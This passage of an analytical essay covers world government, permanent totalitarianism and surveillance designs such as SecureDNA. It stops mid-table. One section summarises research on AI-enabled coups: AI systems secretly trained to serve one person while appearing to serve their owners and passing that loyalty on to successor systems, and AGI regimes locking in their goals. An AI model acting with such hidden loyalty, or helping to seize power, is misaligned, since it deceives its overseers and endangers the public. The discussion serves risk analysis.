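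The Soviet evidence makes it unlikely that a more generous plan would have succeeded. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was an old man by then, but his recollection fits what both governments did. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that Truman refused any agreement to eliminate American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own.

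*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the Baruch Plan for lessons that might apply to later technologies. One is that removing the veto would have changed the law much more than the balance of power. If the Soviet Union had seized a plant in its own territory, the plan's international Authority could have declared it guilty, but stopping it might have meant a world war. To enforce its rulings without threatening such a war, the Authority would have needed forces stronger than any member's, and the great powers would have had to supply them while they still distrusted one another.

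### Russell and Einstein

Albert Einstein wanted to go further than Baruch. In November 1945 he argued in the *Atlantic Monthly* that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain should found a world government and commit all their military strength to it. It would have power over all military matters and could intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority. He said he feared a tyrannical world government, but feared another war more. Two years later, in an open letter to the United Nations, he suggested that if the Soviet Union would not join, the other countries should form a partial world government and allow it to join later. Four prominent Soviet scientists replied that his proposal would serve American capitalists who wanted to dominate the world.

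The philosopher Bertrand Russell also wanted a single authority with a monopoly on major weapons, and for a few years he was willing to threaten war to get it. He argued that while only the United States had the bomb, it could press the Soviet Union to accept international control. He expected the Soviet government to give way, but if it had refused, his policy could have started the war it was meant to prevent.

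In 1951 Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, by the end of the century human life would end, civilization would collapse into barbarism after a great loss of population, or a single government would unite the world. None of these happened, which counts against his confidence that divided states could not survive for long with nuclear weapons. It is much weaker evidence that those states were safe, because no one would be around to check the prediction if human life had ended.

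### Despotism and civil war

Immanuel Kant gave the classic warning against world government in 1795. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), he thought laws lose force as a government extends its range, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free republics that renounced war with one another but kept their independence. Yet he also regarded a world republic as the ideal end of political progress.

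Scholars disagree about how far Kant's warning extends. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he opposed only a world state created by violence, and Arthur Ripstein reads the passage as a rejection of colonialism. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* objects that a violent origin does not by itself make a state despotic, since Kant accepted that civil society usually began with violence. If that is right, unifying peacefully would not be enough to answer Kant's warning.

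In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the liberal philosopher John Rawls agreed with Kant that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire with frequent civil strife as regions and peoples tried to win their freedom.

Size alone is no longer a convincing reason to expect a world state to fall into despotism and anarchy, as Kant did. India has more inhabitants than the whole world did in his day, and it holds competitive elections. A federal world state could also leave most laws to its members, which would give them less reason to rebel. But the technology that makes a vast territory governable could also make its people easier to oppress. Kant did not foresee that cameras and instant communication might prevent anarchy in a world state while leaving despotism in place.

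Forming a world state could be more dangerous than living under one. Jean-Jacques Rousseau commented in 1756 on an earlier plan for a European federation. He thought that only a revolution could establish one, and that the federation might do more harm at once than it would prevent for ages. Bostrom makes a similar point about any attempt to create a singleton by force while other powers can still resist.

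People can reject world government and still want to change the international order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls condemned the extreme injustices of the present order, and that most liberal theorists want international institutions strong enough to limit what sovereign states may do. Almost nobody in these debates wants a centralised, coercive world government modelled on a national one. The disagreement is about how much a less powerful authority could do.

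### One basket, and fewer experiments

Bostrom's own main objection is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. If each of 200 equally populous states has a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny this century, about 20 of them will on average, but the chance that all 200 will is effectively zero if their fates are independent. If a single state with the same 10% risk governs everyone, the average number of people living under tyranny stays the same, but there is a 10% chance that everyone does.

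Real states are not independent, because ideologies spread and strong countries conquer weak ones. A carefully written constitution might also make a world state less likely to fail than an average country. But a world state would have to be extraordinarily reliable to match the protection of having many governments, and its failure might be permanent.

Rival states help protect people from ruinous economic systems. Citizens of a country that falls behind can see that others live better, and they may then copy what works elsewhere or leave. About three million people left East Germany before its government closed the border in Berlin in 1961. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* lists three major dangers, from the most likely and least serious to the least likely and most serious: less diversity and competition, the loss of this escape route, and global despotism.

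Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately maintain different societies within its borders. China did something similar on a smaller scale when it let Shenzhen try market reforms in 1980. A singleton that did this would preserve many useful experiments, but it would decide which ones to allow, and experiments in living without it would be the most likely to disappear.

### Legitimacy

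A world authority would be further from its citizens than any national government. Bostrom accepts that some people might see it as less legitimate, and that it could become slow or drift from the public interest. The voting rules would also be contentious. If seats in a world parliament were allocated by population, India and China would together have about 35% of them and the United States about 4%. If every country had one vote, Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, would have as much voting power as India.

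Citizens would accept a narrow authority more easily. They might let an international body own uranium plants without wanting it to decide how their children are taught, and Baruch promised as little interference as possible in each country's economy. Type-1 dangers would make even a narrow authority hard to accept. If it had to make sure that every country watched its citizens closely, it would be supervising people's private lives, even if its charter covered few subjects.

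The dominant superpower in Bostrom's argument could ignore these problems, at least at first. Foreigners would live under safeguards imposed by a government they could not vote out. Some of their governments would probably try to regain independence, perhaps by secretly developing the weapons that the safeguards prohibited. Legitimacy therefore affects whether the safeguards work, as well as whether they are fair. Bostrom is right, however, that in an emergency an illegitimate safeguard might still prevent a disaster.

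### Wendt and Deudney on where anarchy leads

Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that people need a state to protect them from one another, but he did not think that states need a world state for the same reason. A person alone can die in any fight, while a state can protect its subjects' livelihoods even when its neighbours are hostile. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that nuclear weapons have weakened this distinction. In Wendt's account of his work, missiles cross borders so easily and destroy so much that states are now like eggs, whose shells a determined attacker can quickly break. It therefore makes more sense than it used to for security to be organised on a larger scale than the nation.

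Wendt goes further and says that a world state is inevitable, probably within 100 to 200 years. He argues that weapons alone would not bring it about. States that can destroy each other may prefer a nuclear stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. Even if they would all be safer under a common power, none can trust the others before that power exists, an obstacle the Baruch Plan also met.

He thinks a desire for recognition will overcome it. People want others to accept them as equals, both as individuals and as members of groups, and will sometimes die for it. As long as war is possible, foreigners may kill them merely for belonging to the wrong country. Wendt describes five stages in which states solve more and more of this problem:

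1. States treat one another as enemies with no rights.
2. They recognise each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. They settle their disputes peacefully, but have no duty to help a victim of aggression.
4. They defend one another against any aggressor.
5. They give a common authority the final say over the use of force.

He considers every stage before the last unstable because war grows more destructive and some people still lack secure recognition. States may return to an earlier stage, but the same pressures will eventually push them forward again. A world empire that denied its subjects recognition would not last either, because they would try to break away.

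As evidence, Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. This long decline has recently reversed. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because colonies became independent. Wendt acknowledges decolonisation, but his theory treats every reversal as temporary, which makes it very hard to refute. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, rejects the claim of inevitability because it leaves too little room for human choice.

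Wendt compares the formation of a world state to the growth of an embryo, which inevitably becomes an adult unless disease or death intervenes. Drawing a black ball in the next fifty years would be such an interruption, so his theory does not guarantee a world state. His claim that empires must fall is also uncertain if rulers can use surveillance to detect every revolt before it starts.

In *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney proposes "negarchy", an arrangement in which institutions restrain every party, including the central one, so that neither anarchy nor hierarchy can develop. His historical model is the United States before the Civil War, where the states gave up war and foreign policy to a union but kept their own militias, and the union's institutions checked one another. He applies the same principle to nuclear arms control. For example, rivals could store warheads away from missiles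 under each other's observation, so that nobody could prepare an attack quickly or secretly. Such limits also restrain presidents, who can otherwise order a nuclear strike more or less alone.

Wendt doubts that anything short of a world state could last, because no one could hold a rogue great power to account. Deudney would instead make going rogue slow and visible, so that the other powers have time to respond and no one needs to be supreme. This suits missiles and enrichment plants, which are large and take years to build, but is much less suited to a pathogen that a few people could make in an ordinary laboratory. The American model also has a weakness. The union held for about seventy years, until eleven states tried to leave it over slavery, and it survived only because the central government raised an army large enough to defeat them.

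## Permanent totalitarianism as an existential risk

A world authority strong enough to keep its members from leaving or rearming would also be very hard to remove if it became a tyranny. Whether it could last forever depends on how far the causes that ended past tyrannies would still apply under one government with universal surveillance.

### What permanence adds to tyranny

Most dictators want obedience, but totalitarian rulers also want to remake the people they rule. In "The Totalitarian Threat," a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 collection, the economist Bryan Caplan describes their aim as turning people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants. Hardly anyone wants to change like that, so the rulers have to threaten people, and the threats are credible only if the police carry out many of them. Caplan takes his list of totalitarianism's typical features from the historian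 Richard Pipes: an ideology that covers all of life, a single party under one leader, police terror, party control of the media and the armed forces, and a centrally commanded economy.

The Spanish political scientist Juan Linz distinguished totalitarian regimes from ordinary dictatorships. According to Persuasion's *James Loxton on Democracies and Dictators*, Linz had lived under Franco, whose government was clearly not a democracy but was also quite different from Hitler's or Stalin's. Linz called governments like Franco's authoritarian and thought most undemocratic governments resembled them.

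Caplan estimates that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, about 65 million of them in Maoist China. His figures for communist countries come largely from *The Black Book of Communism*, and historians dispute them. But the main totalitarian regimes didn't last, while authoritarian governments have been much more durable. Hitler's regime fell after twelve years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its citizens after Stalin died in 1953, and China became an authoritarian state after Mao died in 1976.

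Permanent totalitarianism is a worldwide regime of total control that nobody can overthrow or reform. Ord classifies it as an unrecoverable dystopia. Permanence would be hard for any government to achieve. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has a median life of about 34 years, and its chance of lasting 1,000 years is roughly one in 600 million. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, it would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 0.07%, and for a million years, to about one in 1.4 million. It could do so only by removing nearly every cause of collapse, including rare ones.

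A permanent totalitarian regime might not stay violent. Caplan suggests that drugs or genetic engineering could make people too docile to need much punishment.

### What has ended totalitarian regimes

The table lists five causes of collapse or reform. Its entries are judgements made on the assumption that humans still run the government and its surveillance system.

| Cause | Would a world government remove it? | Would universal surveillance remove it? |
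|---|---|---|
| Foreign rivals | Yes, unless the world state split | No |
| Succession | No, but successors would have no freer country to compare with their own | Partly: it could expose some secret reformers |
| Defecting elites | No | Partly: it would make plots harder, except for those who run it |
| Popular revolt | Partly: rebels would have no foreign help or refuge | Largely, as long as soldiers obey |
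| Changing beliefs | Partly | Only if rulers can also detect or control what people think |

Foreign armies ended the Nazi regime. Caplan thinks Hitler would have ruled for life if his foreign policy had been less aggressive, because he faced no serious opposition at home. This is a little too strong, since German officers nearly killed him in July 1944, but by then Germany was losing the war.

Rivals also weaken a regime in peacetime. People in freer countries are visibly richer and happier, and senior officials, who travel the most, are the most likely to notice. A regime can close its borders, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then stops learning from abroad and falls behind countries that might overthrow it. Caplan argues that a world government would not face this choice, because no rival could overtake it if it stagnated. A few totalitarian states that divided the world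 between them, like the three in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be nearly as secure. The greater danger to them would be a province that broke away, liberalised and made the rest look bad by comparison.

Caplan considers succession the main weakness of totalitarian regimes. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping dismantled much of Mao's system. Stalin and Mao were secure in power while millions starved. Their systems changed later, when life was comparatively good and new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice so many lives and so much wealth.

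However, regimes usually survive a change of leader. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. An essay from the Hoover Institution says that those who chose the Soviet economic system kept the status quo from 1930 to 1985, apart from cosmetic reforms. Most of the dictators Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied were authoritarian rather than totalitarian, and the Soviet regime counts as having survived even though it became much less murderous under Khrushchev. Still, the Soviet Union changed leaders several times before Gorbachev took power, and Caplan thinks the Politburo could have avoided him by considering only hardliners.

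He doubts that better surveillance would have helped much, because the danger came from sceptics inside the party who hid their views. He expects more from brain scans, genetic tests for independent-mindedness, or medicine that kept one leader alive indefinitely. I think he underrates surveillance. Gorbachev recalls in his memoirs that on the night before he became leader, he told his wife, "We can't go on living like this." They were walking in the garden because they avoided serious conversations indoors, where someone might be listening, but Bostrom's "freedom tag" would have recorded them outside too.

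Regime insiders are the greatest danger to most dictators. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) counts 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, popular uprisings removed 32, and foreign intervention removed 16. Surveillance would make it much harder for generals to conspire, but it would give the people who ran it a large advantage in plotting. When Khrushchev's colleagues deposed him in 1964, the head of the KGB was one of the plotters.

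East Germany fell to a popular revolt even though it watched its people more closely than almost any state in history. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and 189,000 informers, roughly one informer for every 85 inhabitants. The Stasi knew about the opposition, but when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the security forces did not fire. Moscow would not send troops to help, and tens of thousands of East Germans had already left through Hungary. The people of a world state would have no other country to flee to, and the state would not need an ally's troops, but it would still need soldiers willing to fire on protesters.

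Changing beliefs helped cause several of these events. If people had no free country to compare with their own, they would have less reason to doubt the official ideology. They might doubt it anyway, since people have often invented political ideas without a foreign example to copy. Even if the government could see everything its subjects did, it would still have to guess what they believed.

### Caplan's 5% estimate

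Caplan gives a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 years. He presents this figure as a guess meant to make disagreements clearer. He also gives the probabilities he would assign if he knew certain things about the future.

| What Caplan supposes | His probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
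| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to decide | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries never falls | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two figures differ by a factor of 250. Caplan calls world government the most dangerous political development, and he fears that exaggerated worries about other catastrophes could lead people to create one.

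The contrast is less informative than it looks. A totalitarian government can hardly rule the world while there are 200 independent countries, so the 0.1% would be tiny whatever causes tyranny. The 25% could also include futures in which a totalitarian power conquers every other country and so reduces the number of countries to one. Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically, but someone who thinks conquest is more likely could accept his 25% and still believe a democratic world government would be fairly safe.

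His numbers also fit poorly with his forecast. He writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries, as regional unions modelled on the European Union grow and merge. If "likely" means more than 50%, a 25% risk under a single government puts the total risk above 12.5%. His total of 5% allows at most a 20% chance that the number of countries will fall to one. He may have expected a looser union whose members still counted as independent countries, but that would weaken the argument that unification removes every outside check.

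In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan called a world totalitarian order "probably more likely than most people think". There have been too few totalitarian regimes to support a precise estimate, and he counts the connected collapses of the Soviet bloc as essentially one observation. His conditional figures still show that he worries far more about the loss of independent countries than about any technology.

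Bostrom suggested in *What is a Singleton?* that a country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate other countries. Caplan replied that modern communications made it "highly implausible" that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. Later writers on AI question Caplan's claim.

### Replacing soldiers and officials with AI

Rulers have always depended on other people. The attempted coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within three days after commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could free rulers from this dependence once it can do most of the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. They describe three dangers.

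- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of government replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems designed to obey that leader. Nobody remains who could refuse an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains its systems to serve one person while appearing to serve their official owners. If those systems help to build the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on, and it might eventually reach the army's machines.
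- **Exclusive access.** The leaders of an AI project keep its best systems for themselves. They could then have the equivalent of millions of skilled workers planning a coup, breaking into computers and designing weapons, with few human accomplices who might talk.

The proposed remedies are to build AI systems that refuse to help with coups, to let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and to share powerful capabilities among several institutions. The argument is a forecast, since nobody has carried out such a coup. It also requires AI systems that obey the ruler very reliably, because otherwise the ruler would only replace the risk of disloyal generals with the risk of unreliable AI.

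A successful coup would not make a regime permanent, even if it left one person with unlimited power at home. Other countries would still exist, and the ruler would eventually die. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, deals with the later stage. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost all the intellectual work people can do. Their argument has four main steps:

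1. The founders record their goals in an AI system or a digital copy of a human mind. Unlike a written constitution, it can say how the goals apply to cases that nobody foresaw.
2. The regime stores many copies and compares them regularly, so that it can find and repair any that have changed.
3. AI systems run the government. They do not age, and the regime can test each one against the stored copies, so it never has to hand power to a new generation with different ideas.
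4. The regime holds overwhelming military and economic power, and it spreads its machines widely enough to survive natural disasters.

The second step can greatly extend how long the goals last. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption every year, independently of the others, and the majority corrects the minority at the end of each year. On average, the goals would last about 100 years with one copy, 3,400 years with three, 100,000 years with five, and 80 million years with nine.

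Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such institutions could pursue almost any goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They claim only that this would be technically feasible, not that anyone will do it. The same method could also preserve a liberal constitution.

The calculation depends on the copies' errors being independent. If all nine copies share a design flaw, or someone hacks the program that compares them, the extra copies give no protection. Copying also can't correct a goal that the founders described badly. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI and philanthropy, names lock-in as a weak point in his case for the importance of this century. He calls his earlier treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supports it, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* fills much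 of that gap on preserving information. It does less to show that a real government could reach the starting position, with no rivals and complete control of its machines.

### Why such a regime might decay anyway

A sceptic could still expect a world state with no foreign enemies to decay from within, because frightened people conceal bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, partly because his subordinates knew that unwelcome reports could look like disloyalty. Caplan accepts that totalitarian governments are bad at anticipating disasters, but adds that they can be very good at dealing with the ones they take seriously, as when Stalin built a nuclear bomb remarkably quickly.

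AI surveillance might solve part of this problem. *Authoritarian Surveillance* (Volinz, 2025) describes an old assumption that governments must choose between coercion and information, because citizens tell a democracy what they want while a repressive state has to rely on spies. AI is removing the limit on how much of the spies' material can be read, though Volinz suggests that it may misread the material. A regime that could read everyone's messages would learn about a food shortage even if every official lied about it. But people who know they are being watched change what they write, so the messages would also become less truthful.

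In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a reader of Caplan's online book club asked why the successors of totalitarian rulers so often lost their nerve if repression worked so well. Caplan usually answers that they could see Western prosperity, and that a world state would leave no such outside example. That explains Gorbachev better than Khrushchev. Khrushchev had been close to Stalin's terror and had reason to fear that it would one day reach him, so he might have wanted less of it even without the West's example. Senior officials in a world state would have the same motive.

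In Bet On It's version of the exchange, the other reader doubted that a government so inefficient at everything else could run an efficient thought police. This is partly right, since a regime that ruined its economy would find it harder to repair cameras and replace computers. But governments have often put their best people and equipment into internal security while everything else decayed. North Korea has kept tight control of its population through a famine and two hereditary successions.

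Together, these objections make a permanent regime run by people look very unlikely. Over a few centuries, it would have to survive several weak leaders, palace coups and bad harvests. The objections apply less to a state whose officials, soldiers and technicians were machines, because machines would not fear the next purge or grow tired of cruelty.

### Effects on trust, protest and curiosity

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, 2021) measured how Stasi surveillance affected the people who lived under it. The Stasi organised its work by district, and some district offices recruited far more informers than others. The study compared otherwise similar neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders, using a large household survey to follow their residents after reunification.

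More than a decade after the Stasi disappeared, people from counties with more informers trusted strangers and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, were more often unemployed and were less likely to run their own businesses. If the counties were alike in other ways, the informers caused these differences. The result may not apply fully to cameras, because an informer was often a colleague or a friend, and discovering that betrayal could damage trust in a way that a machine would not.

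Low trust could help a regime survive, since people who do not trust one another rarely organise a revolt. It also makes the regime poorer, which is a worry for a government with foreign rivals but would not be for a world government.

The clearest evidence on AI comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, 2023) combines records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology soon after unrest in their area. The paper uses weather to test whether the technology reduced protest, because people protest more on fine days. Fine weather increased protest less in places that had bought more of the technology.

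The companies that won government contracts benefited too, releasing about 49% more software products over the following two years, including products for private customers. Repression therefore helped pay for better technology, which could make repression easier.

The study measured local protests rather than threats to the government's survival, and it relied on news reports, which may have missed some unrest. In November 2022, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against pandemic lockdowns despite the cameras. The government abandoned most of its restrictions within weeks, although the police traced and questioned protesters. Facial recognition evidently makes protest rarer and riskier but doesn't prevent it when enough people are angry at once.

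Surveillance can also change what people are willing to read. *Chilling Effects* (Penney 2016) examined traffic to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by nearly 30% after newspapers published Edward Snowden's NSA revelations in June 2013, and the longer-term trend turned from growth to decline. Page counts cannot show why any individual stayed away, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. But reading the articles was legal, and hardly anyone in a democracy had been imprisoned for such reading, so a drop this large suggests that even a small threat can lead people to censor themselves.

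### AI surveillance in 2025 and 2026

Democracies now use many of the same tools. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces with live facial recognition and made 962 arrests. The force reported only 10 false alerts, but the software was comparing faces with a list of wanted people, which is much easier than recognising somebody who is preparing a crime. The European Union has restricted police use of live facial recognition since February 2025, with exceptions such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks.

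The sharper disputes are about whom a government watches. Volinz introduces a collection of articles that reject a simple division between authoritarian and democratic surveillance. One describes how the Spanish state infiltrated and spied on Catalan, Basque and left-wing politicians. The collection relies on cases and does not measure how common such abuses are, but the Spanish case shows that elections alone do not stop a security service from spying on the opposition.

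In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Three labour unions sued that October, arguing that the government was punishing people for lawful opinions.

Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its AI models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by declaring the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic's refusal came before its rival OpenAI reached the agreement that one of OpenAI's staff defended in 2026. A company that refuses can delay a government, but another supplier may accept the work.

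### Turnkey totalitarianism

William Binney, a former NSA official, held his thumb and forefinger close together in an interview about the agency's new $2 billion data centre in Utah and said that America was that far from a "turnkey totalitarian state", according to the digital-rights group EFF (2012). A turnkey system is ready to use as soon as it is delivered. A year later, Snowden warned of "turnkey tyranny". Both were warning, as Julian Sanchez did about cameras in every home, that a worse government could take over a surveillance system built with good intentions.

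Paglen (2013), in *Turnkey Tyranny*, thinks the phrase understates the problem because it suggests that tyranny would need an unusually malicious leader. He expects fairly ordinary governments to reach for authoritarian tools as economic and environmental crises worsen. EFF's *Shut Down Turnkey Totalitarianism* (2026), a fundraising appeal, revives Binney's phrase and mentions lawsuits against police who search licence-plate records without a warrant. These records can help to find a stolen car, but they also show who drove to a mosque, a clinic or a political meeting.

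A hostile regime can take over a system that an earlier government built, as happened in the Netherlands long before computers. In the 1930s Dutch officials built an unusually thorough population register, which included each person's religion. After Germany occupied the country in 1940, it used the register to find Jews. About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with about a quarter of those in France. The register explains only part of the difference, since the two countries also had different occupation governments and terrain for hiding. In March 1943 members of the resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry and destroyed about 15% of its cards, which was possible because the cards were on paper and in one building.

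The danger grows over time. If each government has only a 1% chance of being willing and able to misuse the system, the chance that at least one will do so over 25 four-year terms is 22%. Courts, elections and a free press can reduce that risk, but a government that has begun to misuse the system can use it against judges, opposition candidates and journalists.

Even a new government that wants to dismantle the system may fail. Volinz reports Lucas Melgaço's finding that surveillance tools and habits from Brazil's military dictatorship persisted under democracy. Democratic governments had to decide whether to renounce, reinterpret or reuse them.

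Capturing a surveillance system would not by itself make anyone a permanent ruler. Whoever captured it would learn who their opponents were and where they lived, but would still need police to arrest them and soldiers to protect the government. If the system covered only one country, opponents could flee and foreign governments could help them. Robert Wright, who favours more global governance, asks whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which inspectors might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan calls this "best-case thinking", because the inspectors might come to work for somebody else. If the inspectorate covered the whole world and machines replaced police and soldiers, the person who captured it would have most of what a permanent regime needs.

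## Surveillance designed to resist abuse

Turnkey totalitarianism is possible because whoever takes over an ordinary surveillance system gets everything its builders could see. One response is to build the system so that a new owner would get very little. Structured transparency, "provably beneficial surveillance" and reciprocal transparency try to do this, or to limit the damage in other ways. The same four questions apply to each: who defines what is forbidden, who can change the rule, what happens after a coup, and whether the system would catch a method of attack that nobody foresaw.

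### Finding a dangerous order without reading the others

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structured transparency" for systems that enforce standards, set in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and how they may use it. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example because it can show that a suitcase is safe without revealing what is inside. A human inspector would also see the owner's letters and medicines, and so would anyone supervising the inspector. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem.

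SecureDNA, a free system that checks orders for custom-made DNA, shows how software can do the dog's job. Customers want to keep their orders private because they may contain trade secrets. The list of dangerous sequences also has to stay private, since it could help an attacker. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how the system compares the two without showing either to the other side:

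1. The manufacturer's software divides the order into short pieces and turns each piece into a number, a kind of fingerprint.
2. It disguises each fingerprint with a random number and sends it to several key servers.
3. Each server applies its share of a secret key and returns the result.
4. The manufacturer's software combines the results and removes the disguise, which leaves a fingerprint scrambled with the secret key.
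5. A database compares this with a list of dangerous sequences scrambled in the same way, and reports any match.

An example with small numbers shows why the disguise works. Suppose the fingerprint is 3, the manufacturer disguises it by squaring it, and the server applies its key by raising a number to the fifth power. The server receives 9 and returns 9⁵, or 59,049. The manufacturer takes the square root and gets 243, which is 3⁵. The server has applied the key without receiving the 3. Anyone could work backwards from numbers this small, so the real system uses a kind of arithmetic that makes this impractical. The method is an example of secure computation, in which several parties work out an answer together without showing one another their data.

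Scrambling without a secret key would not be enough. The shortest pieces have 30 DNA letters, which allows about 10¹⁸ combinations, and a thousand computers each testing a billion per second could try them all in about two weeks. The key servers prevent this by limiting how many pieces anyone can submit.

A single key server would be an obvious target, so the designers split the key into shares held by different servers. In their example, any three of five servers can apply the key together, and a thief who broke into two would learn nothing about it. The servers also replace their shares regularly, so the thief would have to break into three of them between one replacement and the next.

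The system still reveals to the database how long each order is and any entries it matches. But false alarms are so rare that hardly anyone has a reason to look further. Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA that companies had already made for customers. It refused 0.41% of the genes, all of them closely related to a listed hazard, and produced no random false alarms. The developers ran this test themselves, but the result is far better than anyone could expect from cameras looking for suspicious behaviour.

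In an independent review, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found that the system's servers could not verify who was contacting them. A corrupt server could pose as an honest manufacturer and get around the limits that protect the secret list. The researchers did not break the cryptography, but they demonstrated this attack on their own copy of the system. They judged the risk low and proposed a fix, which the developers included in version 1.1.0.

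Another finding, more relevant to abuse by rulers, is that one organisation, the SecureDNA Foundation, generates the secret key, issues the certificates the whole system relies on and releases the software. Its team told Sherman and colleagues that its main defence against several kinds of misuse is monitoring, which partly depends on software that outsiders cannot inspect. Splitting the key made the servers much safer, but users still have to trust the foundation.

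### Nielsen's provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen asks whether a surveillance system could increase liberty. He would be extremely hesitant to accept Bostrom's Panopticon, and he suspects there are other ways to deal with a vulnerable world, but he thinks the idea shouldn't be rejected without thought. He wants a system that protects people's freedoms at least as well as today, leaves room for most science, and still detects and suppresses catastrophic risks. He wants it to do this "provably", by which he means with very strong guarantees, using mathematical proofs where possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere.

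He offers this as an alternative to "provably safe AI". A proof that one developer's AI is safe would not stop a malicious developer from building another, but surveillance might detect the attempt.

Nielsen is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the average East German. He does not propose these organisations as models, and their record is weak evidence that a world surveillance authority would behave well, because Apple cannot arrest its customers and they can buy a different phone.

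The record of ordinary surveillance agencies makes Nielsen more hopeful, because it leaves reformers many things to try that few agencies have tried. Most agencies have had little outside oversight, have rarely shared the work with organisations that have different motives, and have faced no effective competition. But Nielsen also thinks surveillance is naturally a monopoly, which would make competition hard to arrange. He leaves the design of abuse-resistant surveillance to future work, so for now it is a research goal that nobody can test.

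### Watching the watchers

In *The Transparent Society*, Brin (1998) proposes "reciprocal transparency", which lets the public watch the officials who watch them instead of restricting what officials can see. His *In Defense of a Transparent Society* compares this to a restaurant, where diners could listen to the next table but rarely do, because the people there would notice. If paper screens separated the tables, an eavesdropper could press an ear to the screen without being seen.

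The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks this ignores differences in power. In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, Schneier (2008) gives the example of a police officer who asks for someone's identification. The officer can then search databases and open a file on that person, who gains no comparable power by seeing the officer's badge. Schneier wants cameras pointed at police and officials, and opposes surveillance of everyone else without a warrant or good reason to suspect them.

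Brin asks who would decide which people are powerful enough to watch, and expects the powerful to write the exceptions. This is a real difficulty. But his restaurant analogy doesn't answer Schneier's objection, because diners have roughly equal power, unlike citizens and police. He answers it better by arguing that citizens can join organisations that pool their influence, and that rival elites can hold one another to account.

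In The Christian Science Monitor's *Snooping vs. privacy*, Brin says the public should let its watchdogs see but strictly limit what they may do. He notes that cameras, nearly all privately owned, helped the authorities catch the Boston Marathon bombers quickly in 2013. The cameras helped after the bombs had gone off, which would be too late for a weapon that needs to work only once.

Openness also conflicts with the need to keep dangerous methods secret. If officials had to publish what their software was looking for, they might teach people how to make the weapon. Citizens could still check how often officials opened private records and whom they arrested, but they could not fully check the most important rule, which is what the software looks for.

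The table applies the four questions to the three designs, with SecureDNA as the example of structured transparency.

| Question | SecureDNA | Provably beneficial surveillance | Reciprocal transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines what is forbidden? | The people who maintain a secret list, drawing partly on official lists of dangerous organisms | Not yet specified | Lawmakers, in public view |
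| Who can change the rule? | The same people, and the foundation that releases the software | Ideally, several bodies with different motives | Lawmakers, though citizens can object |
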